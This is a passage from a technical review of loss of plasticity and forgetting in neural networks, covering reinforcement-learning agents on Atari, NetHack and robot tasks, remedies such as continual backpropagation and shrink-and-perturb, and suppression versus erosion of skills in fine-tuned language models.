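Researchers saw hints of this long before they agreed on a name for it. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), psychologists in the early 2000s found that when new examples were added partway through training, small networks learned them less well than the original ones, even with the same amount of practice. In 2020 Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams showed that a modern network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it could be less accurate than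 one trained on all of it from the start. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning. Their agents overfitted to early experience, and many did better when the researchers occasionally reset their networks.

### Five Atari games in rotation

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studied Rainbow, a program designed to play Atari games. Rainbow chooses actions using a network that estimates how much reward will follow each one. It stores recent experience in a replay buffer and trains the network on samples from that buffer.

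The agent played five games in a fixed order, spending 20 million frames on each, and then went back to the first. The researchers did not reset the weights or the buffer between games. The buffer held only a million frames, so data from the previous game soon dropped out.

On its first visit to a game, the agent learned to play fairly well. On later visits it usually learned more slowly and finished with a lower score, and eventually it stopped improving. The researchers compared it with an idealized agent that starts over with a new network at every switch between games. They produced its scores by recording how a new network learned each game and reusing that learning curve for every visit. The idealized agent also forgets everything between visits, so forgetting alone cannot explain why the continuing agent fell behind it.

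Abbas and colleagues plotted the scores as curves, which give only an upper bound on the savings ratio. Whenever the continuing agent failed to reach the fresh learner's final score within a 20-million-frame visit, its ratio for that score was below 1, which counts as a specialization trap. The bound can be tighter for lower scores. If a fresh learner passed one after 5 million frames and the continuing agent did not reach it in 20 million, the ratio would be below 0.25.

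The decline also appeared with ten games, with visits of 50 million frames, and with DQN, an older and simpler agent. It was milder with visits of 10 million frames. The main curves average only five runs because the experiments took more than a month. Abbas and colleagues present the results as evidence that the failure can happen, without claiming that it always does.

Smaller changes often did less damage. When the agent cycled through modes of a single game, it clearly lost plasticity in Breakout but not in Freeway or Space Invaders. When it returned to a Freeway mode, it recovered faster and beat its earlier scores. The Breakout modes with the largest losses gave the player new abilities, such as catching the ball or steering it.

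### Inactive units and vanishing gradients

When an agent that switched between games returned to Alien for its tenth visit, its weights changed only 20% as much as they had on the first. In an agent that played Alien without interruption for the same number of frames, the figure was 75%. The switching agent's loss had grown, so it still had plenty to learn, but its gradients had almost vanished.

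Rainbow's network consists of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When a ReLU outputs 0 for a training example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also 0, so that example cannot change them. After many visits, fewer than 1% of the units in the layers just before the network's output produced a nonzero output.

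If inactive units had stopped the learning, keeping them active should restore it. Abbas and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU with a pair, one receiving the original sum and the other its negative, so that one of the two is almost always active. With this change, called CReLU, the agent matched or exceeded the fresh learner on return visits to all five games. It still forgot each game between visits, and in three of the five it fell far behind an agent that played only that game. CReLU had restored the agent's ability to learn, but the agent gained little from having played a game before.

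### An ant that must relearn to walk

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, showed that the problem extends well beyond Atari to image classification. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a network with no hidden layers. In another test, the network had to distinguish a growing number of classes. It was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch until there were 40 classes, but then it fell behind, and by 100 classes it was 5% less accurate.

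For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints, rewarded mainly for moving forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to adapt how it walked. It learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and limits how far each update can change it. PPO trains on on-policy data, meaning data generated by the agent's current behaviour.

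The ant's average performance over 100 runs was good until the first change of friction and then got worse with each further change. Dohare and colleagues did not train a new agent at each friction value, so the results do not give a savings ratio.

Performance also collapsed when the friction never changed. The average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Researchers typically stop such experiments after 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention. The agent's data still changed during training, because each change in its policy led it into different situations. Dohare and colleagues attribute the collapse to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, which left the agent unable to relearn a good way of walking after it forgot one.

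### What changes in a network that stops learning

Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompanied the loss of plasticity. They studied these changes most closely in networks that classified handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task.

The number of dead units (ReLUs that output 0 for every example tested) rose, and at one learning rate, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. Researchers often use "dormant" more loosely for units that are rarely active.

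The weights also grew. Large weights tend to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

Finally, the layers lost effective rank, a measure of how many independent patterns their units produce. To calculate it, take a layer's outputs on many examples as a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure the strength of each independent pattern. If *p*ₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all the singular values, then

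effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. Most units in such a layer are nearly redundant, so the layer is a poor starting point for a new task.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, argue that these changes are all aspects of a loss of curvature. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a simplified network, they split the error on a new task into independent components, each with its own curvature λ. After *K* steps of gradient descent at learning rate η,

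remaining error = initial error × (1 − ηλ)ᴷ.

Suppose η is 0.01 and the network trains for 1,000 steps. An error component with λ = 1 shrinks to less than 0.01% of its initial size, while one with λ = 0.01 shrinks only to 90%. The network can therefore learn a new task in time only if most of the error is in directions with enough curvature.

Prakash and colleagues measured curvature in ordinary networks at the start of each ImageNet task. Many directions still had useful curvature at task 50, but only a few did by task 300. Networks with less curvature at the start of a task tended to be less accurate at the end of it. The shuffled digits suggest that earlier training causes the decline, because the researchers proved that in an idealized, infinitely wide network, shuffling the pixels does not by itself make the task harder to learn.

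### Causes and side effects

Dead units are one cause of lost plasticity, at least in some networks. Their incoming weights cannot change while they output 0, and keeping units active restored learning in the Atari experiment. But they are not the only cause, since Dohare and colleagues found that networks also lost plasticity with leaky ReLUs, which still pass on a small gradient when their input is negative. Dropout, a common training method that randomly switches off units, made the loss of plasticity worse without noticeably changing the number of dead units, the size of the weights or the effective rank.

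Growing weights probably contribute too. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, reduced but did not eliminate the loss of plasticity on the shuffled digits, and units continued to die.

Low effective rank looks more like a side effect. Shrink and perturb, a method that shrinks the weights and adds noise, almost entirely prevented the loss of plasticity on the shuffled digits, even though it left the network with a lower effective rank than ordinary training. Prakash and colleagues also tried rewarding high effective rank directly, but this alone did not preserve plasticity in any of their four tests, including the ant on changing friction.

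The optimizer can be a separate cause. Adam, the usual choice in reinforcement learning, scales each update by dividing a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With standard settings, the second average responds much more slowly than the first, so a sudden large gradient can produce a huge update. Dohare and colleagues made both averages respond at the same speed, and the ant's performance declined less.

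Loss of curvature is the best candidate for a common cause. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, the remedies that preserved plasticity also preserved curvature. Their own remedy, L2-ER, penalizes large weights and rewards high effective rank. When they removed it, both curvature and plasticity declined, but because L2-ER also changes the weights and the rank, this result does not isolate the effect of curvature. They describe their causal claim as empirical and have not extended their theory to reinforcement learning.

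Other explanations have not been ruled out. *SingularClip* (2026) describes one in which training leads the weights into regions that gradient descent has difficulty leaving. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) link plasticity loss under PPO to how widely the policy varies its actions. They think the causal mechanisms have not yet been clearly identified.

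### Restarting the least useful units

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues propose, replaces a network's least useful units with random ones, much as Grefenstette's method added random newcomers to a population. After each ordinary gradient update, it carries out these steps in every hidden layer:

1. Update each unit's utility *u*, an estimate of how much it contributes to the next layer. The new value is 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|, where *h* is the unit's output and the sum covers its outgoing weights.
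2. Count the mature units, meaning those that have existed for more updates than the maturity threshold. Multiply this number by the replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, pick the mature unit with the lowest utility. Give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to 0, and reset its utility and age.
4. Subtract 1 from the total and continue training.

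A new unit starts with outgoing weights of 0, so it does not disturb what the network already computes. Its utility also starts at 0, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm would replace it immediately. Replacements are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units at a replacement rate of 0.00001.

With continual backpropagation and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant lost little or no plasticity when friction changed. It kept improving throughout the 50 million steps when friction was constant. The penalty alone prevented the collapse only when it was strong, but a strong penalty also kept the ant from finding better ways to walk.

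On the 5,000th ImageNet task, a network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a new network. That is a savings ratio of about 12, so training on thousands of earlier tasks had made the network learn much faster. However, continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting, because it measures each unit's usefulness only on current data.

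Results for these remedies do not always replicate. Dohare and colleagues found that continual backpropagation eliminated plasticity loss when the number of image classes grew, but Prakash and colleagues found that it failed on a similar test. The two groups also disagree about whether a penalty on large weights is enough for the ImageNet tasks. L2-ER preserved plasticity in all four of Prakash and colleagues' tests, but these researchers designed the method themselves and ran most tests only five times.

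### Resets and penalties

A full reset replaces all the network's weights with random ones, which ends any trap but discards whatever the network had learned. An agent with a large replay buffer can relearn from its stored experience, as in Nikishin and colleagues' work. A PPO agent keeps little or no old data, so after a full reset it performs like a beginner.

Partial resets try to preserve more. One version replaces only the final layer. Another, ReDo, resets dormant units at intervals. In a preliminary test on the ant, ReDo with a mild penalty on large weights did much better than standard PPO, but worse than the stronger penalty alone. Shrink and perturb moves every weight part of the way towards a new random value:

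new weight = (1 − β) × current weight + β × random initial weight.

Researchers can apply this occasionally with a large β, or after every update with a tiny one, in which case it is called "soft".

In 2023, Saurabh Kumar and colleagues proposed a penalty that continuously pulls each weight back towards its value at the start of training, rather than towards zero as an ordinary weight penalty does. It adds α × Σ(*w* − *w*₀)² to the loss, where *w*₀ is each weight's starting value and α sets the penalty's strength.

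*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested these and other remedies on agents trained with PPO. In the main experiment, an agent collected blue jewels and avoided red ones in small mazes over ten rounds of training. Between rounds, the researchers shuffled the agent's inputs, replaced all 100 mazes with new ones, or added 100 new mazes to the old ones. They compared each remedy with no remedy and with a full reset before every round.

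| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Reset of the final layer | Failed under all three kinds of change |
| Plasticity injection, which freezes the final layer and adds a trainable one | Worse than no remedy under all three |
| CReLU | Failed with shuffled inputs, worked with new or added mazes |
| ReDo | Some benefit, but worse than no remedy with added mazes |
| Layer normalization, which standardizes the inputs to a layer's units | Worked in training mazes, but inconsistent in unfamiliar ones |
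| Soft shrink and perturb | Helped under all three, with the best results in unfamiliar mazes |
| Penalty on distance from initial weights | Helped under all three |

CReLU worked throughout the five-game Atari experiment but failed on shuffled inputs, so a remedy that suits one kind of agent and change may not suit another. The last two remedies in the table and layer normalization were also the most effective in CoinRun, a platform game. Juliani and Ash recommend combining soft shrink and perturb with layer normalization.

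Their analysis also favours weight growth over dead units as an explanation. When they considered several measures together, weight size, but not the number of dead units, predicted performance in training mazes. In unfamiliar mazes, only the number of dead units did. These are correlations, but the most successful remedies all kept the weights near their initial distribution.

### Whether abrupt switches exaggerate the problem

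Most of these experiments change the task suddenly. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) argue that real environments seldom change this way, so standard tests may overstate the loss of plasticity. They give the example of language, where a word's old and new meanings usually coexist for a while.

In one test, a network had to memorize random labels for images of digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy dropped sharply after 20 tasks. Liu and Mou then made the change gradually, first blending the old labels into complete uncertainty and then blending in the new ones. Doing this in two steps helped somewhat, and 50 steps kept accuracy nearly perfect, with a slight decline after task 35. They found a similar pattern in a text task when they gradually replaced examples from the old task with examples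 from the new one, which is also a form of replay.

Liu and Mou also prove that if each small change only slightly moves the bottom of the valley that the weights occupy, gradient descent can follow it from one task to the next. The proof assumes that each new loss surface is a slightly distorted copy of the last, so it does not cover changes that create or remove valleys.

The evidence that abruptness makes the loss worse is convincing for these tasks, but gradual change does not always prevent it. Dohare and colleagues trained tiny networks on a problem whose inputs changed one bit at a time, and the networks lost plasticity with all six activation functions tested. Liu and Mou did not test reinforcement learning, where an agent's own progress changes its data. The ant's performance collapsed on a floor that never changed, and Juliani and Ash's agents got worse even when the new mazes came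 from the same distribution as the old ones.

### Noisy environments and runaway value estimates

An agent may also stop learning because its estimates of future reward become badly wrong. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated bodies to walk or run while adding random noise to their observations or actions. They used soft actor-critic, an algorithm in which one network chooses actions and others, called critics, estimate future reward. A critic learns partly from its own estimates, so its errors can feed back into training and grow without limit.

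The researchers measured plasticity by giving the critic a small extra learning task and recording how much of the error it could remove in a fixed number of steps:

plasticity = (error before − error after) ÷ error before.

Noisy observations reduced plasticity on the harder tasks, especially running with a four-legged body. They increased it on the easiest task, running with a two-legged body, perhaps because noise kept the agent from settling too early on a simple way of moving. Full resets every 200,000 steps improved performance on the harder tasks. Averaged over all three tasks, the benefit of resets grew with observation noise. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but the benefit did not grow with the noise.

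For the four-legged runner at the highest level of observation noise, the main problem was that the critic's estimates of future reward grew out of control, and training never recovered without a remedy. Plasticity loss alone usually caused only a gradual decline. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy environments, keeping the critic's estimates stable matters more than preventing the agent from overfitting to early experience. Layer normalization mainly kept the estimates stable but allowed some loss of plasticity. Under observation noise, resets kept the estimates stable and preserved plasticity, and they worked better without layer normalization.

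## Pre-trained game agents that forget states they have yet to reach

Dohare and colleagues' ant stopped walking on a floor that never changed, partly because its own changing behaviour kept altering the data it learned from. The same process can destroy skills an agent learned before the current training. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) took agents that could already handle the later parts of a task and trained them from its beginning. The agents often lost those skills before they got far enough to use them.

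### How practice at the start damages skill at the end

A pre-trained agent can reach a game's later states, or situations, only by getting through the early ones. At first it usually fails early, so nearly all its training data comes from early states. Each update changes weights that the network also uses in later states, so the agent's behaviour changes there too. Its rewards don't reflect the damage because it isn't reaching those states. By the time it masters the early states, it may have to learn the later ones again.

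Ostrowski's programs lost functions that no longer earned anything. Here the task never changes and success still depends on the lost skill.

Wołczyk and colleagues distinguish two versions of the problem. In a "state coverage gap", the agent performs well in the later states but has never learned the early ones. For example, a robot arm may be able to pick up objects but not open the drawer they are in. In an "imperfect cloning gap", the agent has learned the whole task by copying an expert, but with small errors that add up, so it seldom gets as far as the expert did. Further training corrects its early mistakes, but its later play deteriorates.

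*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reported signs of this in an earlier Minecraft agent. When fine-tuned without a penalty for departing from its original policy, the agent obtained only early items such as logs and planks. It had probably forgotten how to craft a wooden pickaxe while still learning to chop wood.

### An example with two rooms

The following example adapts a toy problem from Wołczyk and colleagues. An agent must move right five times in a row to cross the first room, then left five times in a row to cross the second. Its policy has two weights, *b* and *w*. It moves right with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

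*z* = *b* − *w*/3 in the first room, and *z* = *b* + *w*/3 in the second.

The weight *b* pushes the agent in the same direction in both rooms, and only *w* lets it treat them differently. Suppose the agent first trains in the second room alone, starting with both weights at 0. Gradient descent changes *b* three times as fast as *w* and might stop at *b* = −3.6 and *w* = −1.2. The agent would then move left 98% of the time in the second room, but also 96% of the time in the first, where left is the wrong direction.

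Now it starts again from the first room, and all its updates come from there.

| Stage of training in room 1 | *b* | *w* | Correct moves in room 1 | Chance of crossing room 1 | Correct moves in room 2 | Chance of crossing room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3.60 | −1.20 | 4% | 1 in 11 million | 98% | 91% |
| Partway | −0.72 | −2.16 | 50% | 3% | 81% | 35% |
| End | 2.88 | −3.36 | 98% | 91% | 15% | 1 in 15,000 |

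In practice, the agent would get some corrective feedback once it began to cross the first room, so the damage might stop sooner. A longer first room would delay that feedback. In the original toy problem, the agent forgot more when the second phase was farther away. It also forgot more when the two phases were harder to tell apart from the agent's input, because the policy then relied more on the shared weight.

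A fresh learner starts with both weights at 0, so it doesn't have to unlearn moving left. Its weights change less than the pre-trained agent's before it reaches 98% in the first room. At that point it is correct 4% of the time in the second room, compared with 15% for the pre-trained agent. The pre-trained agent keeps a small lead in the second room but needs more training in the first, so it may be no faster overall.

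### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game that generates new levels each time, so players have to learn general skills. The pre-trained agent learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program. It averaged 5,218 points with one type of character, the best result for a neural network at the time. But there was an imperfect cloning gap, because the agent rarely left the first dungeon level, while AutoAscend often went deeper.

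Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the agent's average score to 647, slightly below the 776 of an agent trained from scratch. With the best retention method, the score rose to 10,588. A savings ratio would not be very informative here, because the pre-trained agent had already beaten the final score of the agent trained from scratch before fine-tuning began.

To test skills in later states directly, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games when AutoAscend first reached level 4, and another 200 when it reached Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They then let the fine-tuned agents take over. Using imitation to retain skills consistently improved play on level 4. The agent without retention forgot how to solve Sokoban, which brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps much later.

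*Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which the language model Claude Opus 5.5, playing through its own controller program, scored 25,822. This is higher than the 2024 record, but that record is an average, so a single game's score is not comparable with it.

### Montezuma's Revenge and a robot arm

The other two experiments tested state coverage gaps. One used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a temple and rewards are rare. Wołczyk and colleagues pre-trained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then had it play from Room 1. Its success rate in Room 7 dropped sharply, began to recover only when the agent reached that room again after about 20 million steps, and never returned to its original level. With retention by imitation, the success rate stayed close to its original level, and the agent earned a higher overall score.

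Some of the earlier learning survived even without retention. Both fine-tuned agents left the first room quickly, although neither had seen it in pre-training. An agent trained from scratch took a long time to get past the first two rooms. So the agent fine-tuned without retention had forgotten how to handle particular rooms but kept some general ability to explore.

In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. The pre-trained agent always succeeded at the last two stages but could not do the first two. After ordinary fine-tuning, it was almost indistinguishable from an agent trained from scratch. With retention by imitation, it completed all four stages 80% of the time.

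The researchers also varied how many new stages came before the familiar ones, and measured how much pre-training helped on the familiar stages:

forward transfer = (*A* − *A*₀) ÷ (1 − *A*₀),

where *A* is the fine-tuned agent's average success rate over the whole of training and *A*₀ is the fresh learner's. A value of 1 means that the agent succeeded throughout, and 0 means that pre-training gave no benefit. On the final stage, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.18 with one new stage in front and 0.00 with four. Retention by imitation scored between 0.93 and 0.98. A score of 0 suggests that the old skill was worthless by the time the agent needed it, but the agent was no worse off than a fresh learner, so this was not a specialization trap in the strict sense.

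When the familiar stages came first, the agent did not forget them, and ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as retention methods. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, since only the order of the stages had changed.

### Penalizing departures from the old policy

The most direct remedy is to keep checking the agent's behaviour in states it no longer visits. Before fine-tuning, the researchers store a set of states *B* from the earlier training, along with the pre-trained policy's action probabilities in each. They then minimize

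total loss = reinforcement learning loss + β × average over *s* in *B* of *D*(*s*),

where *D*(*s*) = Σₐ π₀(*a*|*s*) ln[π₀(*a*|*s*) ÷ π(*a*|*s*)].

Here π₀(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the pre-trained policy takes action *a* in state *s*, π is the current policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D* is 0 when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. In the two-room example, *D* for the second room would rise from 0 to about 1.8 as correct moves fell from 98% to 15%. The gradient of this penalty would push the weights back toward the pre-trained policy even if the agent never entered the room.

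Wołczyk and colleagues compared this method with three others. Kickstarting applies the same penalty, but to the states the agent is currently visiting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy. Episodic memory keeps old experiences in the replay buffer, so it can't be used with algorithms that learn only from on-policy data.

| Method added to fine-tuning | NetHack score | Montezuma's Revenge | Robot arm |
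|---|---|---|---|
| None | 647 | Forgot Room 7, then partly recovered | Like training from scratch |
| EWC | 3,976 | Kept its skill in Room 7 | Better than no retention |
| Episodic memory | Not applicable | Not applicable | Second best |
| Imitation on stored states | 7,610 | Best | Best |
| Kickstarting | 10,588 | Failed | Failed |

Kickstarting failed in the last two tasks because it made the agent imitate the old policy in early states, where the old policy had never learned what to do. In the two-room example, kickstarting would keep training the agent to go left in the first room. In NetHack, the old policy was reasonable in the early states, so imitating it there did no harm. But imitation on stored states preserved the Sokoban skill better, because kickstarting could not train the agent on a level it had not reached. The NetHack comparison is partly confounded, because the kickstarting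 penalty faded during training while the penalty on stored states stayed constant.

In the robot task, just 100 stored samples were enough to preserve good performance, although the familiar skills dropped further at the start of fine-tuning.

### When the old behaviour is wrong

Penalizing an agent for departing from its old policy also preserves that policy's mistakes. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that retention can stop an agent from improving if the pre-trained policy is poor, and that it may be hard to tell which states to protect.

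*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for fine-tuning agents that first learn from a fixed dataset and then from their own experience. If the pre-trained policy scores higher than the behaviour recorded in the dataset, fine-tuning should preserve the policy. Otherwise, it should reuse the data. The rule correctly predicted which approach would do better, or that they would tie, in 45 of 63 settings, and favoured the worse approach in only 3. Methods that relied on the data did better in 19 of the 23 settings where the recorded behaviour scored higher than the policy.

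Fading the penalty out lets the agent benefit from old behaviour early and depart from it later. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained it with PPO and penalized departures from a version that had learned from 2,000 demonstrations. The penalty faded to zero between 100,000 and 300,000 steps.

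After a million steps, the model succeeded in 93% of familiar test episodes and 77% of unfamiliar ones. Ordinary PPO needed 2 million steps to do about as well. With a constant penalty, the success rates were 86% and 75%. In this experiment, the penalty mostly passed on skills, since the model being trained had not itself learned from those demonstrations.

When PPO started from the demonstration-trained version, with no penalty, old habits hindered it on tests that required different movements. After a million steps, it succeeded in only 51% of these tests, compared with 67% for PPO without the extra demonstrations. It did better on the other kinds of test. These results come from only one or two training runs per setting.

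A policy's behaviour can be retained without keeping its weights. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) found in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that long training on fixed data left policies less able to improve later, even when their scores had stopped changing. Copying the policy's behaviour into a new network before further training raised total scores by 35% with one algorithm and 20% with another, though scores fell on a few tasks.

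### Robot models that act from vision and language

Wołczyk and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion parameters. Later studies of vision-language-action models have mostly looked at whether the models forget earlier tasks when learning new ones, rather than whether they forget the later parts of a single task.

Large models can still forget badly when they learn new tasks by imitation. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), Huihan Liu and colleagues trained the model Pi0 on ten simulated tasks in turn. In one set of tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points. Replaying a fifth of the old data eliminated the loss.

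In a related test, Pi0 regained its best performance on a forgotten task in 6% to 10% of the steps it had originally needed. A small network that had not been pre-trained took longer to relearn than to learn the first time in three of four sets of tasks. This suggests that much of Pi0's forgetting was shallow. But the networks had already trained on earlier tasks when they first learned the forgotten one, so these figures do not give a true savings ratio.

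Forgetting was also severe on physical robots. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a newer version of Pi0 on five single-arm tasks in turn. Its average score was 31.4 out of 100, compared with 86.9 for models trained on each task separately. Replay raised the average to 97.2.

Reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting in Hu, Shim and colleagues' *Simple Recipe Works* (2026). They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In one set of simulated tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average. It fell by 41 points when they trained all the weights, and by 79 when they replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. Adding elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reduced final success from 81%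 to 66%, and there was almost no forgetting for it to prevent.

Success on tasks left out of training also rose, from about 51% to 57%, so training on some tasks did not harm performance on these others. However, the robot could attempt each task from the start, without having to master one to reach the next. The result may also not extend to other kinds of model. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that vision-language models still forgot under reinforcement learning, and that a KL penalty reduced new learning without preventing the forgetting.

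Replay can also protect less than the usual tests suggest. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained Pi0 on successive tasks with replay and confirmed that it hardly forgot them under the original conditions. They then changed the lighting, camera angle, starting position or other details. Pi0 was already less successful under the changed conditions when it had just learned a task, and its success there often fell to almost zero after it learned one or two more.

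Pi0's representations still contained much of the information needed for the task, such as the object's position. A simple decoder trained under the original conditions could not read that information under the changed ones, but one trained under the changed conditions often could. The stored examples had preserved the skill only in conditions like those in which they were recorded.

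## Language models fine-tuned on narrow data

Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on a smaller and usually narrower set of data. Developers use it to teach a language model a subject, a format or a way of responding, and the model's scores on other subjects often fall. The robot model Pi0 regained forgotten tasks with a small fraction of the original training, so a skill can be largely intact even when the score drops. The grammar experiment by Luo and colleagues measured how long a skill survives in this hidden state.

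### A grammar with half its rules missing

Each sentence in the grammar starts as a single hidden symbol, one of 24. A rule expands that symbol into two others, further rules expand each of those into two, and after four levels this produces the 16 tokens that the network receives as input. Every symbol has six alternative expansions at each level, which are synonyms because swapping one for another leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. No pair of symbols can come from two different parents, so each valid sentence has exactly one tree of expansions. With 15 expansions per tree, the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sentences, or about 11 trillion.

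Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token of such sentences. They then deleted three of each symbol's six expansions and continued training the model on the reduced grammar, which allows only about 340 million sentences.

Because the researchers knew the tree behind every sentence, they could test the network's output and its internal representations separately. For the generation probe, the network wrote 8,192 sentences, and the researchers identified the rules it had used. Before fine-tuning, about half of those rules were due for deletion.

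The representation probe starts from a sentence *x* that uses only kept rules. Swapping one expansion for a deleted synonym gives a second sentence, *x*′. The probe compares the network's activations on the two sentences just before it predicts the last token:

similarity = average of *h*(*x*) · *h*(*x*′) ÷ *d*,

where *h* is the list of *d* activations, each rescaled to a common range. A similarity near 1 means that the network still treats the deleted expansion as a synonym. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the hidden symbol with a different one. If the similarity falls to the level of that comparison, the network no longer recognizes the deleted expansion as a synonym at all.

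### Fast suppression, slow erosion

The network soon stopped using the deleted rules, but the similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to fall.

Suppression started at the bottom of the tree and moved up. The time it took at level ℓ was roughly proportional to *k*^(ℓ/2), where *k* is the number of expansions kept per symbol. With three kept, each level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal, because rules near the top of the tree have a weaker statistical link to any single token. Their derivation strictly holds only for the bottom level. The representations of different levels, however, began to erode at about the same time, as expected if the cause was general drift in the weights.

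The time to suppression is inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to erosion is inversely proportional to its square. If suppression takes 1,000 steps and erosion takes a million, then at a tenth of the learning rate they would take 10,000 and 100 million. Training that stops as soon as the behaviour has disappeared would then have gone one ten-thousandth of the way to erosion, instead of one thousandth. The learning rates in the experiment spanned a factor of ten, so this example stays within the tested range.

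Luo and colleagues could also change the time to erosion without changing the time to suppression. In one test, they moved every weight slightly back towards its pre-trained value at each step:

new weight = weight + ηλ × (pre-trained weight − weight),

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the pull. A strong pull kept the representations intact for the whole run, although the network still stopped using the deleted rules. Weight decay is the same formula with zero in place of the pre-trained weight, and it had the opposite effect. It acts over about 1 ÷ (ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps if η is 0.0001 and λ is 0.1. When this was shorter than the usual time to erosion, the representations disappeared after roughly that many steps.

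### A bilingual model that sees only English

The researchers found the same sequence in ordinary text. They trained a model with about 34 million parameters on passages that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French.

One test of whether the model still understood French compared its representations of normal French sentences with those of the same sentences with their words shuffled. These representations became much more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model was losing the ability to tell meaningful French from nonsense. Before then, a relevant French passage helped the model predict the next sentence as much as a relevant English one did. By the end of fine-tuning, French passages barely helped.

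The results were similar when the researchers fine-tuned on French instead, replaced French with Turkish, or turned off weight decay. Each fine-tuning result comes from a single run. In 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter code-writing models fine-tuned to use one formatting style, the two timescales separated only in some cases.

The small model began to lose its French early in a fairly ordinary fine-tuning run. Each step used 32,768 tokens, so the 100-step delay amounted to about 3.3 million tokens. Larger models may take longer to begin losing abilities.

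### When a forgotten skill comes back quickly

Earlier studies had found that language models can recover skills they seem to have lost. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites two from 2024 in which a little retraining restored the skills. It also describes a proposal by Suhas Kotha and colleagues that a fine-tuned model may misidentify the task, in which case a well-chosen prompt can restore the skill. Luo and colleagues suggest that the skills in such models are suppressed but not yet eroded.

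Quick recovery stops once the representations erode. The bilingual model regained its French almost immediately when mixed training resumed after 100 steps of English. After 1,000 steps or more, relearning French took about as long as it did for a model trained only on English. The savings ratio was then about 1 with the English-only model as the fresh learner, but still above 1 with a randomly initialized network, because knowing English helps in learning French. The bilingual model had therefore lost most of the benefit of its earlier French but was not in a specialization trap. The grammar network did fall into one at its lower three levels after very long fine-tuning.

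Prompts may fail to bring back a suppressed skill even when its representations are intact. When Luo and colleagues gave the grammar network the first halves of sentences that used deleted rules, it usually interpreted those halves correctly but completed the sentences with kept rules.

### Supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning

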